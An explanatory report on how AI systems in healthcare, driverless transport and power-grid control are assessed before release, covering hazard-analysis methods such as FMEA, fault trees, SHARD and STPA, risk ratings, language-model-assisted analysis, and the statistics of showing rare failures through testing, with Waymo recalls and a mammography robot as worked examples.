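# Risk assessment and stress testing of AI before release in healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure

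## What is assessed before release, and what makes AI harder to assess?

Pre-deployment assessment is the analysis and testing done before an AI system is sold or used, to judge whether its risks are acceptable. In healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure such as power and water, a wrong output can injure or kill people. Developers, and often outside reviewers and regulators, therefore look for ways the system could cause harm, test it under hard conditions and decide whether to release it.

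Most of the methods are older than machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which software learns its behaviour from examples. They were developed in process plants, railways and industrial machinery, where engineers had a similar argument about ordinary software some forty years ago. Until the 1980s, simple electromechanical relays ran the logic of industrial safety systems. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists questioned whether they should be used for safety at all. Software was harder to inspect than a relay, its faults could stay hidden until some operating condition triggered them, and every change could introduce new ones. The industry eventually responded with IEC 61508, an international standard published in 1998 that sets out how to specify, build and check such systems.

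### Three systems and the basic terms

The scan reader is software that examines head CT scans and flags those that seem to show bleeding inside the skull, so a radiologist can look at them first. Several companies sell such products. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran one for three months on emergency scans at a Geneva hospital and compared it with the trainee radiologists on call.

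Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had 4,488 driverless taxis in November 2026, going by the recalls described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The grid adviser monitors an electricity network and, when a line is about to carry more power than it safely can, suggests how to reroute the flow by switching connections at substations. A human operator decides whether to follow the suggestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI-based tool of this kind in the control room of a transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid. Operators use it to plan for the next day's congestion, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026). Other designs work in real time, when the operator may have only minutes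 to act.

A harm is an injury to someone, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the spinning drum is a hazard. If the door opens mid-cycle, water may spill onto the floor, or someone may reach in and crush their fingers. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Lundteigen writes it as Risk = F × C for each hazardous event, where F is how often the event happens and C is the range of possible consequences. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of likelihood and severity.

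| System | Conditions it is designed for | A hazard | A harm that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | Head CT scans of adults in an emergency department | The software passes over small bleeds | A radiologist leaves an unflagged scan until last and the patient dies |
| Driverless taxi | Mapped roads in one city, in ordinary weather | The car enters lanes closed for roadworks | The car hits a worker |
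| Grid adviser | One country's high-voltage network | The software suggests a switch that overloads another line | Lines trip one after another and a region loses power |

A failure occurs when a system stops performing a required function, or performs it outside set limits. A system can also be dangerous without failing. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. A car that does this perfectly may still cut across someone, so it needs a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

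Verification checks each stage of the work against what the previous stage specified. Validation tests whether the result suits its purpose. Suppose the specification for an AI that reads scans requires it to catch 92% of the bleeds in a test set. Verification would measure how many it catches, and validation would test whether radiologists in a busy hospital treat bleeding patients sooner when they use it. A product can meet the 92% requirement without speeding up treatment.

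Khlaaf also distinguishes risk assessment from risk management, which people often confuse. A risk assessment is a systematic study that identifies, evaluates and reports the risks of one system. Risk management is the continuing process by which an organisation handles all its risks, and it includes risk assessments. A company may therefore have an excellent, certified management process but a poor assessment of the product it is about to sell.

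### The usual order of work

Industries use different names and draw the lines between steps in different places, but the work mostly runs in this order:

1. The developer defines the operating domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed for. Vehicle engineers call it the operational design domain; for medical devices the nearest equivalent is the intended use.
2. Engineers list the hazards and their causes by a structured procedure, hazard analysis.
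3. They rate each risk and compare it with the level that the authorities, the company or society will accept.
4. They reduce the risks that are too high, by changing the design, adding a safeguard or narrowing the operating domain.
5. They test the system, both in ordinary conditions and in stress tests, which use deliberately difficult, rare or altered conditions to make it fail.
6. They argue the case for release, in some industries through a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
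7. Whoever has the authority approves the release. Depending on the law, that may be a regulator, an independent body or the company itself.
8. The operator monitors the system in use.

IEC 61508 divides the same process into sixteen phases, from first concept to decommissioning. Slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, list the eight elements of the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, the last of which continues for as long as the system is in service.

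Every step after the first depends on the operating domain. Khlaaf points out that evidence that a car drives safely on a motorway in clear weather does not show whether it can handle city streets or a storm. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf criticises the developers of general-purpose AI models for defining no such domain, which leaves assessors with an unmanageable number of uses to consider.

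In practice, developers repeat the steps when monitoring reveals a problem. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo had no software fix ready. The same day it barred its cars from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Waymo had to return to the first step for all 3,791 vehicles in the recall.

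### Random and systematic failures

Some failures are random, such as a relay wearing out or a capacitor failing. Nobody can predict which unit will fail or when, but an engineer with records of thousands of units can state a failure rate and plan around it. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or programming, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. The technical report ISO/TR 12489, as quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, puts the probability of a systematic failure at 1 once those conditions hold. A replacement part would have the same mistake, so fixing the failure requires changing the design.

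The distinction matters because the standard defence against random failure is duplication, which does not protect against an error that both copies share. Suppose each of two safety channels fails to act once in every thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If both follow the same faulty specification, they fail on the same demands, and the combined rate stays at one in a thousand. Ron Bell, a former chair of the international working group on functional safety, called this class of failure the limiting factor on safety. One remedy is to build the second channel with different technology, but Bell noted some evidence that this may help little with software, because most of the mistakes are in the specification.

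Learned models fail systematically. Their developers design the training procedure, which, as Khlaaf puts it, determines how a model learns but not what it learns. The model's behaviour comes from the data. If the training scans included few bleeds of some unusual shape, the resulting weakness is a design error, even though nobody wrote it, and it will appear each time the model is given such a scan.

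Engineers still quote failure probabilities for such models, and there is a sound way to define them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines an image detector in an emergency braking system. The detector is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. The paper defines the probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong answers when images arrive at random, so the randomness comes from the images. This figure is useful, but it holds only for that mix of images and doesn't show which conditions cause the failures.

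It can also mislead when images come in sequence. The paper's model combines the answers to several images and treats each miss as independent, so a detector that misses one image in a hundred would miss three in a row only once in a million. But three successive frames show the same pedestrian in the same bad light, and whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next two.

### What else is different about AI

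People use machine learning largely for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. For example, no one can fully describe what bleeding in the head looks like in every patient, so there is no full specification to verify the system against. Lundteigen describes the training data as an implicit specification, vaguer than a conventional one, and gives this as one reason why the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still the current one, does not permit AI. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, suggests some possible approaches, and committees are turning it into a formal standard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. A wider gap makes the system more likely to meet inputs that nobody planned for.

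That leads to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If the condition is rarer in the new data, a smaller share of the model's flags will be right, even if its skill is unchanged. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* covered 375 emergency patients, of whom 62.7% had a bleed. Among the head-injury patients in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, the share was 38.4% after major trauma and only 9.6% after minor trauma. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites one product as catching 92% of bleeds and wrongly flagging 4% of clear scans. At those rates, it would raise about 577 correct flags and 15 false ones per thousand patients in the first group, so 97% of its flags would be right. Per thousand patients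 with minor trauma, it would raise about 88 correct flags and 36 false ones, so only 71% would be right.

In one study covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read scans that the software had wrongly flagged. The problem could be worse in practice, because the arithmetic assumes that the 92% and 4% figures stay the same, and a new scanner or a different population may change them. Even a change that does no harm takes the system outside the conditions its assessors studied.

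Every copy of a model also has the same errors. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make that mistake on the same day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. Identical copies can also be repaired quickly, and Waymo had new software on every car within two weeks of starting. Even so, Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the cars from its freeways.

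Software updates can introduce faults. Waymo's software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts the movements of others, this feature began to make cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Any assessment of the earlier version would have been correct for that version but out of date after the release. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

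How people use the output also matters. A radiologist may skim the scans that the software left unflagged or, after a week of false alarms, stop taking the flags seriously. Either habit can cancel the benefits found in testing. GridOptions is meant to prevent both. As Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it, the tool gives operators the evidence for and against a range of options, rather than a single recommendation that they might accept or reject outright.

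*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score, argues that developers have exaggerated the novelty of AI and abandoned sound engineering practice as a result. Conventional hardware also fails in odd ways, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, and showing that a component works correctly has never been enough to show that the whole system is safe. Blaming the operator is not new either; factory owners did it when machines injured their workers. The criticism is partly fair, because ordinary programs also have identical copies, updates and careless users. But a system that learns its behaviour has no full specification, and without one developers lose the usual means of catching these other problems early.

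How much testing can reveal before release depends on the sector. Patients vary from one hospital to the next, so good results in one place may not carry over, but a hospital can at least test an AI that reads scans in a silent trial, running it on live cases while hiding its output from the doctors. Developers can test vehicles on roads as much as their budgets allow, but the events that matter most, such as deep water across a fast road at night, are so rare that a test fleet may never encounter them. Testing an AI that advises grid operators on a live grid could black out a region, so most testing has to happen in simulation. Even there, engineers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible configurations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the number of switching configurations for a test network of 118 substations at up to 2^532,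 or roughly 1 followed by 160 zeros.

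## How do engineers work out what could go wrong?

Engineers can't test an AI system in every situation, so they first use hazard analysis to decide which situations are worth testing. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that industry has more than 100 techniques for this, but analysts regularly use only a few. The main ones differ in whether the analyst starts with a part, an accident, a step in a process or a command.

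MammoBot, a prototype robot at the University of York, can illustrate all of them. Breast screening requires patients to hold their upper bodies in awkward positions, which many wheelchair users cannot do, and staff can't hold them in place because of the X-rays. MammoBot supports the patient with two arms. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the robot's hazards while they could still change the design cheaply.

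### Starting from a part: FMEA

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system and the ways each could fail. For each failure mode, they write down the likely causes and the worst effect on the whole system. They then score, usually from 1 to 10, how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

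Each MammoBot arm has a force sensor in its wrist. If the sensor reads too low, the controller would make the arm press too hard, which might hurt the patient. With invented scores of 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection, this failure has a risk priority number of 8 × 3 × 5 = 120. A broken status light might score 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. The team would deal with the sensor first, perhaps by adding a second one.

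A team using FMEA considers one part at a time, so it can easily overlook an accident caused by two failures at once, or one in which nothing breaks.

### Starting from an accident: fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one accident and asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until reaching simple events such as a dead microphone. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough on its own, and with an AND gate if they must all occur together.

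Suppose the accident is that MammoBot's arms keep moving after the patient wants them to stop. She can say "stop", or the radiographer can press a button on the screen. The arms keep moving if both routes fail (an AND gate) or if the controller ignores all stop commands (an OR gate above it). The voice route fails if the microphone is dead or the speech recogniser misses the word. Here are some invented probabilities per request:

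- The microphone is dead: 0.001
- The recogniser misses the word: 0.02
- The radiographer does not press the button in time: 0.05
- The controller ignores stop commands: 0.0001

The voice route fails with probability 1 − (0.999 × 0.98), or about 0.021. Both routes fail with probability 0.021 × 0.05, or about 0.00105. Adding the controller's probability of failure gives 0.00115, or about one request in 870.

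The analyst also lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. This tree has three: the controller fails alone, the microphone and the radiographer both fail, or the recogniser and the radiographer both fail. The last accounts for almost nine-tenths of the accident's total probability, so improving the recogniser would help far more than improving the microphone.

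Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the failures are independent. They may not be, because a patient in pain may speak too faintly for either the recogniser or the radiographer to hear her. If the radiographer misses half of the requests that the recogniser misses, the arms keep moving after about one in 100 requests, nearly nine times as often as if the failures were independent. The real robot also has hardware emergency stops, which this small tree leaves out.

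### Starting from a step: HAZOP and SHARD

Engineers have used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) since the 1960s. A team goes through a design and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to what should happen at each point. In a chemical plant, "reverse" might prompt someone to ask what happens if liquid flows backwards through a pipe. The guide words help the team notice deviations they might otherwise miss.

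SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) applies the same idea to information, using five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Commission means something happens when it should not, and value means the content is wrong.

Stefanakos and colleagues drew a flowchart of a screening session, with advice from radiographers and people with spinal injuries, then applied the guide words to every action and decision in it. One decision is whether anybody has asked the robot to stop. Here, "omission" means the robot misses the request, "commission" means it stops because of a misheard word, "late" means slow speech processing delays the stop, and "value" means only some of the motors stop. The team rated "commission" a low hazard and the other three high. They recommended several separate ways to stop the robot, at least one of them independent of the screen software.

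Their table lists 77 deviations at 18 actions and decisions, 33 of them rated high. Acting early was rated high more often than acting late. A robot that moves before the patient is ready can injure her, while one that hesitates usually just irritates people. Of the 12 "early" deviations, 7 were high, compared with only 2 of the 14 "late" ones, which were noticing a fault late and obeying a stop request late. Ten of the other late deviations were only annoyances.

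### Starting from a command: STPA

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part works as designed. A brake that works perfectly is still dangerous if a computer applies it during take-off. The method has four steps, which Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, take from the handbook that Leveson wrote with John Thomas:

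1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each dangerous case is an unsafe control action.
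4. Work out why each might happen, and write requirements to prevent it.

MammoBot's control loop starts with the radiographer, who approves each planned movement, makes small adjustments by remote control, takes the X-ray and releases the patient. The robot's controller turns the movement commands into motion of the arms, which move the patient. Thermal sensors track her posture and wrist sensors measure how hard the arms are pressing, so the controller can keep adjusting. The radiographer sees the robot's status on a screen and also watches and listens to the patient. The patient is a controller too, because she can agree to continue or tell the robot to stop.

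Giving the command to expose the X-ray while the patient is still settling could spoil the image, and she would need a second dose of radiation. The table traces this unsafe action and two others to the requirements that address them.

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | What could follow | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiographer takes the X-ray before checking that the patient is still | Hurry | Unnecessary radiation | The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms |
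| The radiographer accepts the detected posture before it has settled | Too much trust in the automation | The robot plans its movement from the wrong position | The system waits for a minimum time after any change of posture, and the screen marks unsettled readings as provisional |
| The patient does not tell anyone that she is in discomfort | Difficulty communicating | The robot carries on | The radiographer checks on her before each X-ray and major movement, and a stop request works whatever the screen is doing |

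The team found 35 unsafe actions this way and rated 19 of them high. They also listed seven errors that could happen at any stage, such as misreading a status light. Together, the two analyses led the team to tighten all 19 original requirements and add eight new ones.

The team had already covered technical faults with SHARD, so they applied STPA only to what people might do. The totals of 77 and 35 therefore don't show that SHARD is the better method. Some hazards appear in both lists with different causes. For example, the team traced an early X-ray to a failed interlock using SHARD and to a hurried radiographer using STPA. A designer who knew only one of those causes might not guard against the other. But both lists come from a flowchart and expert opinion, and nobody has yet compared them with what happens in a clinic.

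STPA also produces a lot of material. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to harm. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified 317 unsafe control actions for electric air taxis flying between London and Silverstone. They took only the 110 most important through to the last step, which produced 432 requirements. After ranking these and removing duplicates, they had 124 high-priority requirements, 56 of which existing aviation rules and procedures did not cover.

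### How do they rate the risks?

STPA has no built-in way to rate risk, so analysts who need to set priorities have to add one. They usually use a grid of severity against likelihood. The grid in MIL-STD-882E has four levels of severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and five of likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In Khlaaf's example, a skin cancer classifier whose training images under-represent some groups of patients is rated 2B, meaning critical and probable.

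Under ISO 26262, an international standard, car makers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability is how easily the driver or somebody else could prevent the harm. The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest.

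Suppose a steering assistant pulls a car towards the next lane on a motorway. Someone could die, so severity gets the highest rating, S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure also gets the highest rating, E4. Most drivers could correct the steering, so controllability gets C2, one below the worst. Together, these ratings give ASIL C. In a driverless taxi, nobody is at the wheel to correct the steering, so controllability becomes C3 and the same fault is rated ASIL D.

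None of the three scales measures how often the software goes wrong. Exposure concerns roads and driving habits, which car makers have data on. The ASIL then determines how rigorously they must develop and check the function. This is a sensible approach when the software's failure rate is unknown.

The likelihood of harm from a learned model is very hard to estimate. For example, to estimate how likely the scan-reading software is to cause harm by missing small bleeds, an analyst needs to know how many patients have them, how often the software misses them, and how often the radiologist then reads those scans too late.

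The first figure varies between hospitals. At the 92% detection rate used earlier, the software would miss about 8 bleeds per thousand patients with minor trauma, but about 50 per thousand in the emergency group, where most patients had a bleed. Measuring the second requires a test set with enough small bleeds, since the average for all bleeds may be much better. The third depends on working habits that radiologists will develop only after they start using the product. Engineers can get some of these figures from testing, but they need a great many cases to show that a failure is rare.

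Stefanakos and colleagues rated only how serious and immediate the consequences would be, which avoided the problem of estimating likelihood. Elizebeth and colleagues asked experts to score likelihood as one of several factors in their ranking. A team can use either approach to decide what to work on first, but not to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

### Do the older methods suit AI?

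Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees are the wrong tools for AI because they suit hardware parts that fail at random, whereas learned models fail systematically. Analysts who study parts separately can also miss behaviour that appears only when the parts work together. Her paper dates from March 2023, and she posted it to a preprint server in June 2026.

In MammoBot's fault tree, the failure rate is harder to estimate for the speech recogniser than for the microphone. A manufacturer can measure how often microphones fail by running thousands of them, but the 2% for the speech recogniser depends on who is speaking, in what accent and how loudly.

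Conventional software also fails systematically, so standards such as ISO 26262 require stricter methods for more dangerous functions. Khlaaf doubts that this will work as well for AI because, when she wrote, many of the strongest checks did not carry over to learned models. One such check is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Careful engineering of the code around the model is still worthwhile. In one of her examples, a calculation error sets a self-driving car's speed limit to an invalid value, and the car accelerates out of control.

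Her other main claim is that a risk rating is meaningful only within a defined operating domain. She proposes that assessors describe the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, any legally protected groups affected, and the assets at stake. They would then look for hazards in each combination of these. A general-purpose model would need a separate assessment for every intended use. That is a lot of work, but a single rating can't adequately describe a system like the scan reader, whose rate of missed bleeds is six times as high in one group of patients as in another.

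People who adapt the older methods reply that a table of failure modes can still be useful without failure rates. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, replace broken parts with six questions about a model's output:

- Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable?
- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
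- Variability: does the same input always give the same output?
- Stability: does a small change in the input greatly change the output?
- Uncertainty: does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report how sure it is?
- Robustness: does it get worse gradually near the edge of its operating domain?

They apply these to an imaginary assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The assistant could fail by repeatedly changing its recommendation or by giving one that the controller cannot understand in time. After a few bad experiences, a controller may ignore the assistant or follow it without understanding why, and a list of broken parts would include neither problem.

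Others prefer to adapt STPA, which Khlaaf also recommends. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that analysts need to ask different questions about different kinds of AI, because a linear model, a system that learns by trial and error and an opaque generative model go wrong in different ways. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue for using STPA on any product that contains machine learning. They say the harms that developers call "unintended" are often just harms that nobody looked for.

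Khlaaf is right that engineers should not put a probability for a learned component into a fault tree as if it were the failure rate of a relay. But they should still list failures and trace their effects, and FMEA remains the natural method for the cameras, sensors and motors around the model.

### Which method finds more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested three of the methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They formed three groups of seven and gave each group three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method for each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to use it to find safety requirements for the software.

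| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Students produced nearly twice as many requirements with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as with fault trees, but STPA took about a third more time. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use.

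The result is weaker than it looks. The first column adds up to exactly 100%, which suggests the total was the three lists added together. If so, the percentages measure how long each list was and don't account for hazards that all three groups missed. A long list may also contain trivial requirements. The types in the second column came partly from Leveson's own classification, which may favour her method. Each average comes from three group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis. None of the systems used machine learning.

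Other comparisons have had different results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid forward collisions and got similar results. Elizebeth and colleagues cite several studies in which STPA found everything the older methods did and more. They also cite a comparison on a forward collision system in which STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. Using both methods is safer for a product that combines a learned model with physical parts, if the team has time to do both properly.

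### Can language models do the work?

Much of hazard analysis is repetitive, and language models can produce long lists of hazards quickly. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. With human supervision, it then merged these into 50 distinct hazards. Some were useful and unexpected, such as the app sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas, but they did not measure how many hazards the model had missed.

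Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave the same model a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions. Reviewers judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 wrong. In two earlier studies that the paper cites, about half or less of the output was correct. The researchers also asked the model for 50 scenarios that could lead to harm, and reviewers judged 49 correct and useful.

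That second score is hard to believe. The analysis was of aircraft brakes, but the prompt included some hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned them. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. The example also came from a public handbook, which the model may have seen in training.

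Later tools leave less to the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which ordinary code creates a blank entry for every way each command could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The blank entries prevent the model from skipping a category, but the tool can still miss a hazard if the control diagram leaves out a command or the model wrongly dismisses an entry. The paper also warns that such tools cite safety standards that do not exist and write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

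To measure the share of hazards missed, researchers need a trusted list to compare with and a rule for deciding when two descriptions mean the same thing. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses by meaning instead of by shared words, the match rate rose by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry.

They came closest to measuring what the tool misses when they ran it on its own design and checked the result against 29 safety principles. A pair of strong models recovered 26 of the principles, and a weaker pair recovered 15. But the tool's instructions already contained the principles, and the scoring relied on matching words, so these figures are weak evidence of how many hazards a model would find in an unfamiliar machine.

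Hazard analyses completed by professionals are a better standard for judging models. *SAFARI* (2026) compares the output of several leading models with real analyses from the car industry, including the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. But this kind of comparison measures agreement with the company's analysts, so a model could lose marks for finding a hazard they overlooked.

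## How much testing would show that a serious failure is rare?

Engineers can use hazard analysis to list the ways a system might fail, but for a learned model they need testing to estimate how often each failure will happen. Even a long test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is unlikely to be high, not that it is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. It gets through one case with probability 1 − p, and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a run of n cases without a failure would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p for which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

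(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise think a technique safe because none of their patients had been harmed.

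A scan reader that catches 92% of bleeds would miss about 24 in a test set of 300 bleeds. If a better product missed none, its miss rate would probably be below 3/300, or 1%. A single miss would raise that bound to 4.7/300, or 1.6%. Only scans with a bleed count toward the 300. In the study cited earlier, 9.6% of patients with minor trauma had a bleed, so the developer would need about 3,100 scans from such patients to find 300 bleeds.

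Suppose that 20 of the 300 bleeds were in patients who had previously had brain surgery, whose scans look unusual. For them the bound is about 14% (the shortcut gives 15%, because it is less accurate for small n). Software that misses one bleed in seven in this group would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need 300 bleeds from this group alone. Collecting them without selecting for these patients would take 4,500 bleeds in total, or about 47,000 scans of patients with minor trauma. The developer would do better to seek out such patients and report their results separately.

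The rule holds only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and all involve the same system. Suppose the 300 bleeds came from 100 patients with three scans each, and the software got each patient's three scans either all right or all wrong. The test would then contain only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method that allows for correlation between trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that small departures from independence can change the answer significantly.

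Tests also often differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides across the United States after its cars had repeated incidents in closed freeway lanes, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Driving on city streets, for however many miles, could not have put a bound on the rate of those incidents. In stress tests, engineers deliberately choose hard cases, so the share a system fails is weak evidence of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

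### How many miles would a driverless car need?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. At the time of the report, Google's fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

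Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a company needs fewer miles to measure them:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

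The last row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and gives the company an 80% chance of showing it. The number for deaths is so large because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99, but the cars' total could easily be ten higher or lower by chance. The company would need 215 billion miles to show a 5% improvement. If its cars halved the death rate, it would need about 1.1 billion by the same formula, which is only approximate for so few deaths.

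Driverless mileage has grown substantially since then. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. In March 2026 it was adding over 4 million a week (Waymo, 2026), and at that rate 275 million miles takes about 16 months. The total reached 271.3 million by the end of June, according to Waymo's safety data page. In October the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, said the autonomous total was above 300 million, the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

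Driving more than 275 million miles is not enough by itself to show that deaths are rare, because Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes that none occur. A single death would raise the figure to about 435 million miles. Their benchmark also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

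Almost all of these miles also came after Waymo had begun carrying passengers. In early 2023 it had roughly a million miles, and a million miles without a death would show only that its death rate was no more than 275 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive enough miles to prove its cars safe before releasing them, and this is still true when safety is measured by deaths.

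### Why can't testing alone show the lowest failure rates?

Testing can more easily show that failures are rare enough in cars than in aircraft. Human drivers have about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. A critical system on an airliner must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

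*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

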